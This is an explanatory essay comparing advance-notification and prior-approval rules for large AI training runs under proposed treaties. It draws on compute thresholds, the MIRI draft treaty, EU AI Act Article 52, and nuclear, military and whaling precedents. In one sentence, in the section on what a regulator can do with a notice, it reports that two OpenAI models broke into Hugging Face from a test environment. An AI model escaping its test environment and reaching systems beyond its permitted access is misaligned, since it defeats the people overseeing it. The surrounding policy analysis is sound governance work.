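# Advance notification versus prior approval of large training runs under an AI treaty

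## What notification and approval regimes are

Advance notification and prior approval are two rules that an international treaty could apply to the training of large AI models. A training run is a computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Under advance notification, anyone planning a large training run must announce it before it starts but does not need permission. Under prior approval, the run may not start until an international body approves it. Both rules normally apply only to runs above a certain size. No treaty known to be in force contains either rule. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several treaties that would, and the drafts differ on which rule to use and the size of run at which it applies.

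### One run under two rules

Suppose a company wants to train a language model on 20,000 rented Nvidia H100 chips. It plans to start on 1 March and finish just over eight weeks later. On 1 February it files a form with its name, the location of the data centre, the expected size of the run and the start date.

If the treaty requires only notification, the international body records the filing and may write back with questions. Even if the body finds the answers alarming, the company can lawfully start the run on 1 March and have a trained model by the end of April. To stop the run, the body has to persuade the company's government to step in or use some other power that the treaty gives it.

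Under prior approval, the company files on the same day, probably with far more supporting material. If the reviewers are still working on 1 March, the company cannot start training, and its chips do other work or stand idle at its expense. If approval comes on 10 April, training begins then. If the reviewers refuse, the company cannot train the model. A slow or inconclusive review therefore delays the company under prior approval, whereas under notification it means the body loses its chance to act before training starts.

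### Why the rules attach before training starts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total number used in a training run measures the run's size. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. An H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At half that speed, 20,000 H100s perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach a total of 5 × 10²⁵ in 58 days.

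The company can calculate nearly the same figure before it rents any chips. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, then multiply the result by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers already do calculations like this when they budget for a run. Most proposals use a FLOP threshold to decide which runs the rule covers because both sides can know the number in advance and an inspector can check it afterwards.

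The model's capabilities are much harder to know in advance. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system. They use FLOP instead because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training.

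Waiting until a model exists would give a reviewer better evidence but less control over the model. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy or a thief can steal, and nobody can recall the parameters once a developer has published them. Scher and colleagues add that if a dangerous model already exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which takes more invasive measures. Under rules that apply before training starts, reviewers have poorer evidence, but a refusal can still prevent the model from being created.

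Compute is a rough proxy, as its defenders acknowledge. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, since some specialised models in biology or chemistry could be dangerous at sizes far below any general threshold. Improvements made after the main training can also raise capability as much as a five- to thirtyfold increase in training FLOP. The capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to also rises over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that pace, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ today. Their draft therefore lets the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council, at first the United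 States and China, approves it.

Drafters also have to decide which computation counts towards the total. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data. The EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and under its counting method developers cannot lower their count by switching to a less precise number format.

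### Who does what

The developer designs the run and will own the model. The operator runs the data centre, and in the example above it is a separate company that rents out its chips. A treaty directly binds only the State Party, the country that has joined the treaty and must answer for developers and operators on its territory. The international body receives the filings and, in some designs, decides on them.

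*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, outlines how developers, chip operators and governments or an international body could work together on notification. A developer would notify its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the operator would check that the notice exists before giving the developer access to the chips. Without that check, a notification rule would depend on the honesty of the companies it covers. The Board also says the arrangement could grow into a licensing system in which developers must register to use large-scale computing. A notification regime would therefore put in place much of what prior approval requires.

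### Five designs, from mildest to strictest

Between a bare announcement and an outright ban there is room for several rules.

If the treaty requires only notice, a company files and can then start training whenever it likes. Unless the treaty sets a minimum notice period, the company could file a month or an hour before the run. The treaty body learns only who is training, where, and on what scale.

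A notification regime can include a waiting period between filing and the start of training. If the period is thirty days, a company that files on 1 February may not start before 3 March, even if no one objects to its plan. The body that receives the notice still cannot refuse the run, but it can use that time to ask questions or warn the government concerned, which may have its own power to halt the run.

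To a company whose plans cause no trouble, tacit approval can feel the same as notification with a waiting period, since in both cases the run can begin once the deadline passes. But under tacit approval, the body can refuse before the deadline, which makes the run unlawful. If it doesn't answer in time, the company has permission, which is likely to be harder to revoke later than it would have been to withhold. The MIRI draft comes close to this design in one provision, which allows the technical body to grant a "presumption of approval" to medium-sized runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. However, the article on training sets no deadline after which silence counts as approval, so the presumption favours the applicant without guaranteeing a start date.

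Under explicit approval, a training run cannot start until the authority approves it, however long the authority takes to respond. The MIRI draft requires this for most medium-sized runs. Inspectors from the United States and from China must both approve in writing, and either may withhold approval. Approving a run is different from licensing a developer, though one treaty can require both. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for controlling AI hardware and training. Four include approval by an authority before training, and two of those four also license developers or users.

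If a treaty bans training runs above a cap, the reviewer has nothing to decide about them, but drafters tend to include exceptions. The MIRI draft permits exemptions above its cap for supervised activities that the technical body considers safe. Other proposals reserve very large runs for a joint international laboratory.

This ranking concerns only the start of a run. A body that only receives notices but can order a pause during the run may have more control than one that approves everything put before it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends giving national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when the risk is unacceptable. The MIRI draft combines approval at the start with a mid-run pause.

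### Several rules in one treaty, and where the lines fall

A treaty can set different requirements for runs of different sizes. In the MIRI draft, runs below 10²² FLOP need neither a report nor approval. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the State Party must report the run before it starts and the inspectors must approve it. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, because many models from before the treaty would already exceed the main cap and their parameters are often public.

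Koopmanschap and Barten compare these numbers with those in three other proposals: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Proposal | Oversight begins (FLOP) | Prohibition begins (FLOP) | Rule between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 10²² | 10²⁴ (post-training: 10²³) | Report and explicit approval |
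| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Licence and approval before training |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Licence and approval before training |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ | None |

The 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP run by the company with 20,000 chips would therefore be illegal under the MIRI draft and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but the company could apply for approval under the proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues. In domestic law, the run exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, but not the 10²⁶ that triggered reporting under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked.

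The gaps in the table are larger than they look because each step in the exponent is a factor of ten. The company's chips would pass 10²² FLOP after about 17 minutes, 10²⁴ after 28 hours, and 10²⁷ after more than three years.

The proposed thresholds differ largely because their drafters have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards systems far beyond human ability, so they deliberately set their cap below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by their count between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. They chose their lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, for a more practical reason. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. Aguirre, by contrast,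 leaves room for much larger models under licence, as do Miotti and colleagues.

None of these figures has a firm scientific basis, and Scher and colleagues call theirs best guesses. The other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulation at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti co-wrote both the proposal that starts at 10²¹ FLOP and *A Narrow Path*, which starts at 10²⁵.

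### Where governments stand in December 2026

Governments have not yet reached the point of choosing between notification and approval, and the framework proposed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres could include either rule or neither. On 23 November 2026, he asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

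In September 2026, a group of leaders urged UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They also asked for mandatory testing before deployment, which would happen after training is over. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed the call by 22 September, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

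Britain, France and Japan joined the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl with the names of nine states and nine companies. The signatories promise common evaluation methods and better incident reporting, and the developers among them commit to building in ways to shut a model down, including during training. The declaration does not require anyone to announce a training run or get permission to begin one.

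The United States and China, whose inspectors would hold the veto in the MIRI draft, are also missing from the Paris list. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that their presidents met in Washington on 25 September and agreed only to continue a dialogue on AI and discuss a mechanism for incident notification. Incident notification concerns things that have already gone wrong. At home, President Trump brought together a number of top executives the same month, and they signed an agreement that *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation.

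## How advance notification works

A notification rule has to specify which event requires a developer to file. The event could be ordering the chips, settling the model's design or passing a threshold during the run. An early event gives the recipient time to react but little solid information, because the developer is still making decisions. The closest rule in force is Article 52 of the EU's AI Act. It is the law of only one bloc, but it requires companies that put models on the EU market to tell a public authority about a large model, sometimes before training begins.

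### Article 52 and its two-week deadline

A developer must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk, or after it becomes known that it will. The Commission expects a company to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks begin. If it falls short, the company must keep counting during training and notify the Commission if the total is on course to pass 10²⁵. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

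Even on this reading, a lawful notice can arrive after training has started. Suppose the company with 20,000 chips can argue that it didn't know the size of its run until it fixed the final configuration on 26 February, three days before the start. Its deadline is then 12 March. By that morning the run has used about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it passes 10²⁵ the same day. The requirement to notify "without delay" should make the company file sooner, but it doesn't set a date.

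The company can train the model without waiting for the Commission to respond. In its notification, it can argue that the model does not present systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The company carries the burden of proof, and its extra duties continue during the review and afterwards unless the Commission accepts the arguments. Planned safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they address. The decision settles how the law classifies the model, and training can continue whatever the outcome.

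The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to Article 52 or to the 10²⁵ figure. The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Apple, Amazon and Google, had called that figure outdated and wanted it raised, Euronews (2025) reported.

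Article 52 also applies only to models with a link to the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models they never release publicly may still fall under the Act. The Commission's test covers a model used internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others. A treaty rule could avoid this question by applying to the training run, whatever the company plans to do with the model.

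### When a developer knows the size of a run

The phrase "becomes known" is open to dispute over what a company knew and when. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, by dividing model development into stages. Their dates are approximate because they worked from limited public information and informal conversations with company staff.

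| Stage | Typical timing | What the developer can report |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate parameter count, the most compute available |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of training data |
| Scaling experiments (small trial runs) | 2–6 weeks before | A tested design and better estimates of compute |
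| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | The exact total |

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give notice when they commit resources to a training run. By then a developer can confidently estimate the total compute but has not yet used most of it. They acknowledge that this leaves regulators little time to prepare. That is a modest drawback for the EU, because the Commission has no decision to make before training. Having only a few days would be a much bigger problem for a treaty body that hoped to send inspectors or alert a government.

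The scheme also depends on training having a clear start. Some developers may move towards updating one model continuously, so that compute accumulates over months without the developer ever committing to it all at once. For those cases, Erben and colleagues suggest that a company give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. When one company extends another's model, they would count the original training as well and require notice once the combined total is reasonably certain to cross the threshold.

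### What the notice contains

When compute triggers the notice, the Commission initially asks the developer to estimate the total compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how it arrived at the estimate. This minimum does not include safety plans or test results, although a developer that disputes the classification has reason to send forecasts of the model's performance.

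Erben and colleagues would ask developers for enough detail to check their estimates of training compute, including the number and type of chips for each phase of training, how efficiently the developer expects to use them, the dataset's size, the shortest and longest likely duration, and a timeline with milestones. They also mention a more demanding idea, in which the developer predicts how the finished model will score on certain tests. The regulator would take a poor forecast as a sign that the developer does not understand what it is building.

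With those details, a regulator can calculate the run's size both from the chips and from the parameters and training text. In the running example, each method gives about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. This test would catch careless misreporting, but a company could divide both figures by six and report a run below 10²⁵ FLOP with the estimates still in agreement. The regulator would therefore also need outside evidence, such as energy use or records from the company that rents out the chips.

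In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the US Commerce Department to collect reports from companies on training above 10²⁶ operations, including planned training. The reports also had to cover the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the order as the first example of a compute threshold in practice. In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report every quarter on any such run they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have thirty days to answer.

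Reports that look six months ahead give far more warning than Article 52 for runs that a company plans early. But because the reports are quarterly, a company that decided on an eight-week run the day after filing and started within a month could finish before its next report was due. Nobody learned how often that would happen, because the department never adopted the proposal after the order was revoked in January 2025. Some campaigners want a stricter version. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* include a plan for a US register of every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, with the custodians of the hardware separately reporting how much computation it performed.

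### What the recipient can do with it

After a notice arrives, the recipient can ask questions, inspect, warn other governments or look for someone with the authority to stop the run. The EU has given some of these options to its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents and information, access and evaluate models, and require corrective measures, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

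The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional requests about their safety duties. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to be ready.

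In September a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded developers that in extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls recall the EU AI Act's sharpest instrument. All three measures affect a model's availability on the market, and none requires a developer to stop training, so a company willing to give up European customers could finish the run and keep the model.

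If the Commission learns of a model without being notified, it can still classify the model as a systemic risk. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It must also publish a list of the models it classifies as systemic risks, which governments elsewhere can read, but the Act does not require it to warn those governments before a training run begins.

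How much the office can do with a filing depends on its staff. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics within the EU complain about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A notice about the start of training also doesn't cover what happens afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The Act has a separate duty to report serious incidents, and a treaty would need one too.

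### How much warning is enough

Governments have given one another advance notice of dangerous activities for decades. The lead times vary widely because recipients need the time for different things.

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union (now Russia) notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The recipient only needs to know that the object on its radar is a test, not to stop the launch, so a day's notice is enough if it reaches the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks in advance, but the radar crews never received the news.

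A day's notice of a training run would achieve much less than a day's notice of a missile launch. No government has to decide within minutes whether heavy activity at a data centre is an attack, so the notice would serve mainly as a record.

The Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, gives other states more ways to respond. A state must notify the others at least 42 days before an exercise involving 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks, and state its purpose, dates, location and forces. For larger exercises it must also invite observers. Other states can demand an inspection, which the host must accept until it has met its annual quota. They can also ask for an explanation of unusual military activity and expect a reply within 48 hours. They can't cancel the exercise, but the six weeks' notice is meant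 to give them time to examine it closely and adjust their own plans.

The Vienna Document lets states wait until an exercise begins to announce it if the troops involved had no warning. Russia used these snap exercises heavily, including one in February 2014 that involved about 150,000 troops while its forces were seizing Crimea. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if it exempted training runs that developers decided on at short notice. The right to ask questions has also failed in a crisis. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia about the forces massing on its border. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed, and it invaded less than two weeks later.

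If AI developers had to give 42 days' notice, it would be due at about the start of the scaling experiments in Erben and colleagues' table. The developer could then name the data centre and describe the design, but might have to correct its compute estimate later. That seems tolerable if the aim is for inspectors to see the site before training starts, as long as the treaty lets the developer update its filing.

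### Notice at the decision to build

Countries that accept full safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must give it design information about new nuclear facilities. Code 3.1 of the agency's detailed arrangements with each country sets the timing. The 1976 version normally required the information at least 180 days before the facility first received nuclear material.

By that point the facility might be almost finished. A country could spend years building an enrichment plant in secret without breaking the rule, then announce it with six months to go. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA's governing board adopted a modified code, which requires a country to provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build or authorises construction. This gives the agency years more notice in some cases, and it can ask for changes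 that make the plant easier to inspect while they are still cheap to make.

Iran accepted the modified code in 2003. In March 2007 it announced that it was suspending the modified code and returning to the 1976 version, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that a country cannot alter these arrangements on its own and that the safeguards agreement has no mechanism for suspending them. In September 2009, Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant under construction at Fordow, near Qom. Iran said it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build there and expected the plant to operate in 2011. The notice came well before the deadline under the 1976 rule but about two years late under the modified one.

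The two readings led to opposite verdicts on the same building only because they used different triggers for notification. For AI, a notice filed when the chips are in place and the configuration is final corresponds to the 180-day rule, which counts back from the arrival of nuclear material, while one filed when a company decides to prepare a run, perhaps a year ahead, corresponds to the modified code. Erben and colleagues are right that estimates at that earlier stage are very uncertain, but an early notice can serve a different purpose from a precise one. A treaty could require a rough filing when a company decides to prepare a run and a detailed filing shortly before the run starts, much as the IAEA receives preliminary information first and fuller designs later.

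An enrichment plant is a large, specialised building that satellites can photograph, but a data centre built for ordinary commercial work can be switched to training with little visible change. A company could therefore claim that it decided to start training only last week, and inspectors would need internal planning documents or staff testimony to prove otherwise.

### Research whaling and review without a veto

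Some notification regimes add a non-binding expert review. The whaling convention of 1946 has worked this way for research permits. A government may allow its nationals to kill whales for scientific research and decide how many. It must send the proposed permit to the International Whaling Commission early enough for the commission's Scientific Committee to review it and comment, but the committee cannot refuse the permit.

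Japan relied on this provision after the commission halted commercial whaling in the 1980s. Its second Antarctic research programme, which began in 2005, set an annual target of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales. Scientists on the committee disputed the need for these numbers, and the commission passed resolutions asking Japan to reconsider, but the hunt continued.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 2010. In March 2014 the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, because the programme's design and conduct were not reasonable in relation to its stated aims. It ordered Japan to revoke them. Japan had by then killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme. The court also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit its plans for review, even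 though the programme itself broke the convention.

The review was still of some use to Australia's case, because the research plan Japan had filed gave the judges a text to compare with the number of whales it killed and the science it produced. But the ruling also required a substantive rule that Japan had broken and a court with jurisdiction over Japan, and a duty to notify does not by itself provide either. Japan later withdrew disputes over living marine resources from the court's jurisdiction. In late 2015 it sent its fleet back under a new research programme, although an expert panel had concluded that Japan had not shown a need to kill the whales. It left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

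Delay would be a bigger problem for this design in AI than in whaling. The whaling case took nearly four years, but a ruling could still protect whales in later seasons. A 58-day training run would finish before the parties had exchanged their first written arguments.

### The case for notification

Supporters can argue that notification avoids delay, since a backlog at the treaty body would not hold up the developer. The paperwork is also light, because a company about to commit thousands of chips has already worked out most of the required information. At a high threshold, few companies would have to file. The Commerce Department expected no more than about fifteen companies to meet its reporting thresholds.

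Notification also requires governments to give up less, because a state that reports the runs on its territory keeps the right to decide whether they go ahead. That may make notification possible between rivals who would never grant each other a veto. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement, even though it was no longer cooperating on inspections. The United States' current resistance to international regulation of AI, which the EU's technology chief Henna Virkkunen acknowledged, according to Uuk, also suggests that notification would be easier to agree on than prior approval.

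A body that can't refuse training runs has fewer ways to abuse its position. It can't delay one company's run to help a competitor, or demand concessions unrelated to safety in return for approval. It can still leak what it learns, but leaks are easier to address with confidentiality rules than biased vetoes are.

Advance notification could also provide evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait. The report defends California's frontier AI law, which requires disclosure and gives public bodies ways to check it, as a source of evidence for later policy. An international register of training runs could do the same for a treaty. After two years, treaty members would know how many runs cross a given threshold and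 how accurate the estimates were before deciding whether any runs should need approval.

Leading developers asked for something similar in 2023. In comments to the US government that June, Anthropic proposed a confidential registry in which companies would record large runs with their home government before training began, giving the type of model, the computing infrastructure and safety plans. Microsoft had also called for advance notification of large training runs in its May policy blueprint, but as one condition of a licence.

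By 2026 the argument had moved to the release of finished models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a proposal that OpenAI published in June. The proposal would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the company could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail testing. The two companies disagree about whether the government should have the power to refuse, but at a later point than the start of training. Some outside groups still want to know more about development itself. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed making companies disclose how they use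 AI to build new models.

### Notice alone stops nothing

One objection to advance notification is that a company can file an accurate notice and then train a dangerous model. If the treaty is meant to prevent some models from existing, recording their creation does not achieve that. The whaling case supports this objection, since Japan met every procedural duty while it went on killing whales for nine seasons.

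Defenders of notification can reply that stopping a run is the job of other bodies, which need to know about it first. A national government may have emergency powers over companies on its soil, and a data centre operator may be able to suspend a customer. Large runs usually last for months, so even a notice that arrives on the first day leaves time to act before the model is complete. A duty to notify also makes secrecy an offence in itself. In the dispute over Fordow, the IAEA could object by pointing to the dates when Iran decided to build the plant and when it informed the agency, without having to prove that Iran wanted a bomb.

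This reply is persuasive when a private company plans a run that its own government would rather prevent, because the notice reaches officials who have the authority and the wish to intervene. The reply is much weaker when the government supports the run or is paying for it, as Ukraine's unanswered questions in 2022 illustrate. Other states then know about the run but can respond only with ordinary pressure, such as sanctions or restrictions on chip exports, which may take longer to work than the run takes to finish.

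A power to pause runs in progress, like the one in the MIRI draft, would close part of that gap. But a government that rejects a veto before training is unlikely to accept one halfway through, after its company has spent money on the run.

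## How prior approval works

Prior approval lets a treaty body veto a training run, which notification does not. A treaty must also specify what form permission takes and what happens if the body doesn't respond, and two drafts from the same circle of authors differ on both points. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the book draft), is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would lead to human extinction. The second, the MIRI draft, was published two months later by Scher and colleagues and keeps much of the book draft's wording. Both drafts ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and exempt runs below 10²², so approval matters for the runs in between.

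### One application, two procedures

Suppose a company in Brazil wants to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens of text. Training it would take 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, or about three weeks on 512 H100s. Brazil, as the State Party, reports the planned run on 1 February.

Under Article IV of the book draft, the filing goes to a new International Superintelligence Agency and contains all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. Brazil must also give the agency's staff supervised, logged access to the training data, with protection against copying. The staff may ask for any further document and may refuse the run if Brazil does not show them enough of the data.

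If the agency has not answered by 3 March, thirty days after the filing, the company may start unless the agency gives notice that it needs more time. The agency can do this any number of times, although Brazil may appeal against an excessive delay. The deadline therefore protects the company more against the agency overlooking its filing than against a slow review.

Under the MIRI draft, a similar filing goes to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert staff. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then be on site at the Brazilian data centre and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either country's inspectors can withhold approval or require changes. No deadline applies, so the company cannot start on 3 March or any later date without both approvals.

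Once training begins, the procedures are nearly the same. The international body may monitor the run and ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. It can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. Both drafts leave the details of monitoring to a future annex.

| Clause | Book draft | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | All of it | All of it |
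| Training data | Supervised access | Part of the filing, with supervised access |
| FLOP estimate | Required | Required |
| Permission | Arises after 30 days without an answer, unless the agency extends the period | Exists only when US and Chinese inspectors give it in writing |
| Monitoring | Checkpoints on request, power to pause | The same |
| Sharing of information | None, unless the agency finds a violation | With the United States and China |
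| Carve-outs | Two-thirds vote of a 15-member council | Decision of the technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |

The MIRI draft lists the data itself among the contents of the filing, but companies probably wouldn't have to hand over this valuable asset in practice. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language account of the draft, gives the example of staff reviewing the data in person at a secure training facility, and the draft forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices away.

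The drafts differ more over who grants carve-outs, which are exemptions for activities such as medical technology. Under the book draft, ten of the fifteen council members could grant a carve-out for a large medical model even if the United States voted against it, whereas under the MIRI draft either the United States or China could block it alone.

### Why silence stopped counting

The commentary on the MIRI draft's training article explains the thresholds at length but gives no reason for replacing the thirty-day rule with written approval. In one version of the report, Scher and colleagues write in the commentary that "reporting but not approval" strikes a balance for medium-sized runs, although the clause they are explaining requires written approval. Another version omits that sentence. MIRI restated the approval requirement in May 2026, so the sentence appears to be left over from an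 earlier plan.

That earlier plan probably had a different purpose for the middle band. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), an August 2025 talk on a draft then in progress, described a central international body modelled on the IAEA. The body would monitor medium-sized training to learn whether AI capabilities were rising and why. If the aim is to keep the body informed, tacit approval does little harm, because the body has the filing whether or not it replies and can still watch the run.

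The notes on the MIRI draft's institutions come closest to giving a reason for requiring explicit approval. Under that draft, the United States and China verify compliance in parallel, which Scher and colleagues explain should give each country the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible. The governing council also shrank from fifteen countries deciding mostly by majority to two deciding by consensus. Tacit approval suits this arrangement poorly because an international official's failure to reply would not assure China that an American run is safe. A signature from China's own inspector would mean that someone it trusts has looked at the code.

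### Moving the chips

The Brazilian company may need permission even to obtain the chips it would train on. Both drafts require clusters larger than 16 H100s to be housed in declared facilities, and both control the movement of chips. Under the book draft, a State Party must give at least 14 days' notice of a planned transfer, domestic or international, and the transfer may not go ahead unless the agency has had the opportunity to observe it. The MIRI draft has the same notice period and right to observe, but it also requires the Coalition Technical Body to approve the transfer first.

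The book draft's next article, on chip production, already bars any sale or transfer of AI chips that the agency has not authorised, with a presumption of approval when the chips stay among treaty members. Scher and colleagues keep that presumption. Their new sentence mostly settles which of two overlapping clauses governs a delivery, although it looks like the same move from notice to permission. Both drafts allow emergency transfers to be checked after the chips have moved.

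The MIRI draft sets no deadline for the technical body to answer a transfer request, so a company can use the 14 days to work out the earliest date its chips can move, but not the latest. A company that buys new hardware for a training run would need one approval for the delivery and another for the run, and a delay in the first would push back the second.

A treaty could reasonably require only notice for chip deliveries but prior approval for training runs. State Parties must keep a register of their clusters, including serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. An inspector who learns too late that a rack of chips has moved can look for it and have it returned, but nobody can do the same for a model after its owner has copied it.

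### Leaving the decision to national regulators

Several other proposals require approval before training but give the decision to the developer's own government. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sorts AI systems by three properties. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. It is strong in generality if it can do a wide range of things, including some it was not trained for, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best.

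A developer would have to register a planned model with a national authority if the model was expected to be strong in two of these properties. If it was expected to be strong in all three, the authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training began. Training above 10²⁷ FLOP would be banned until governments agreed to lift the cap. Aguirre rates GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as strong only in generality, so these tiers would place no requirements on its training. MuZero, a game-playing system, is strong in generality and intelligence, so it would need to be registered.

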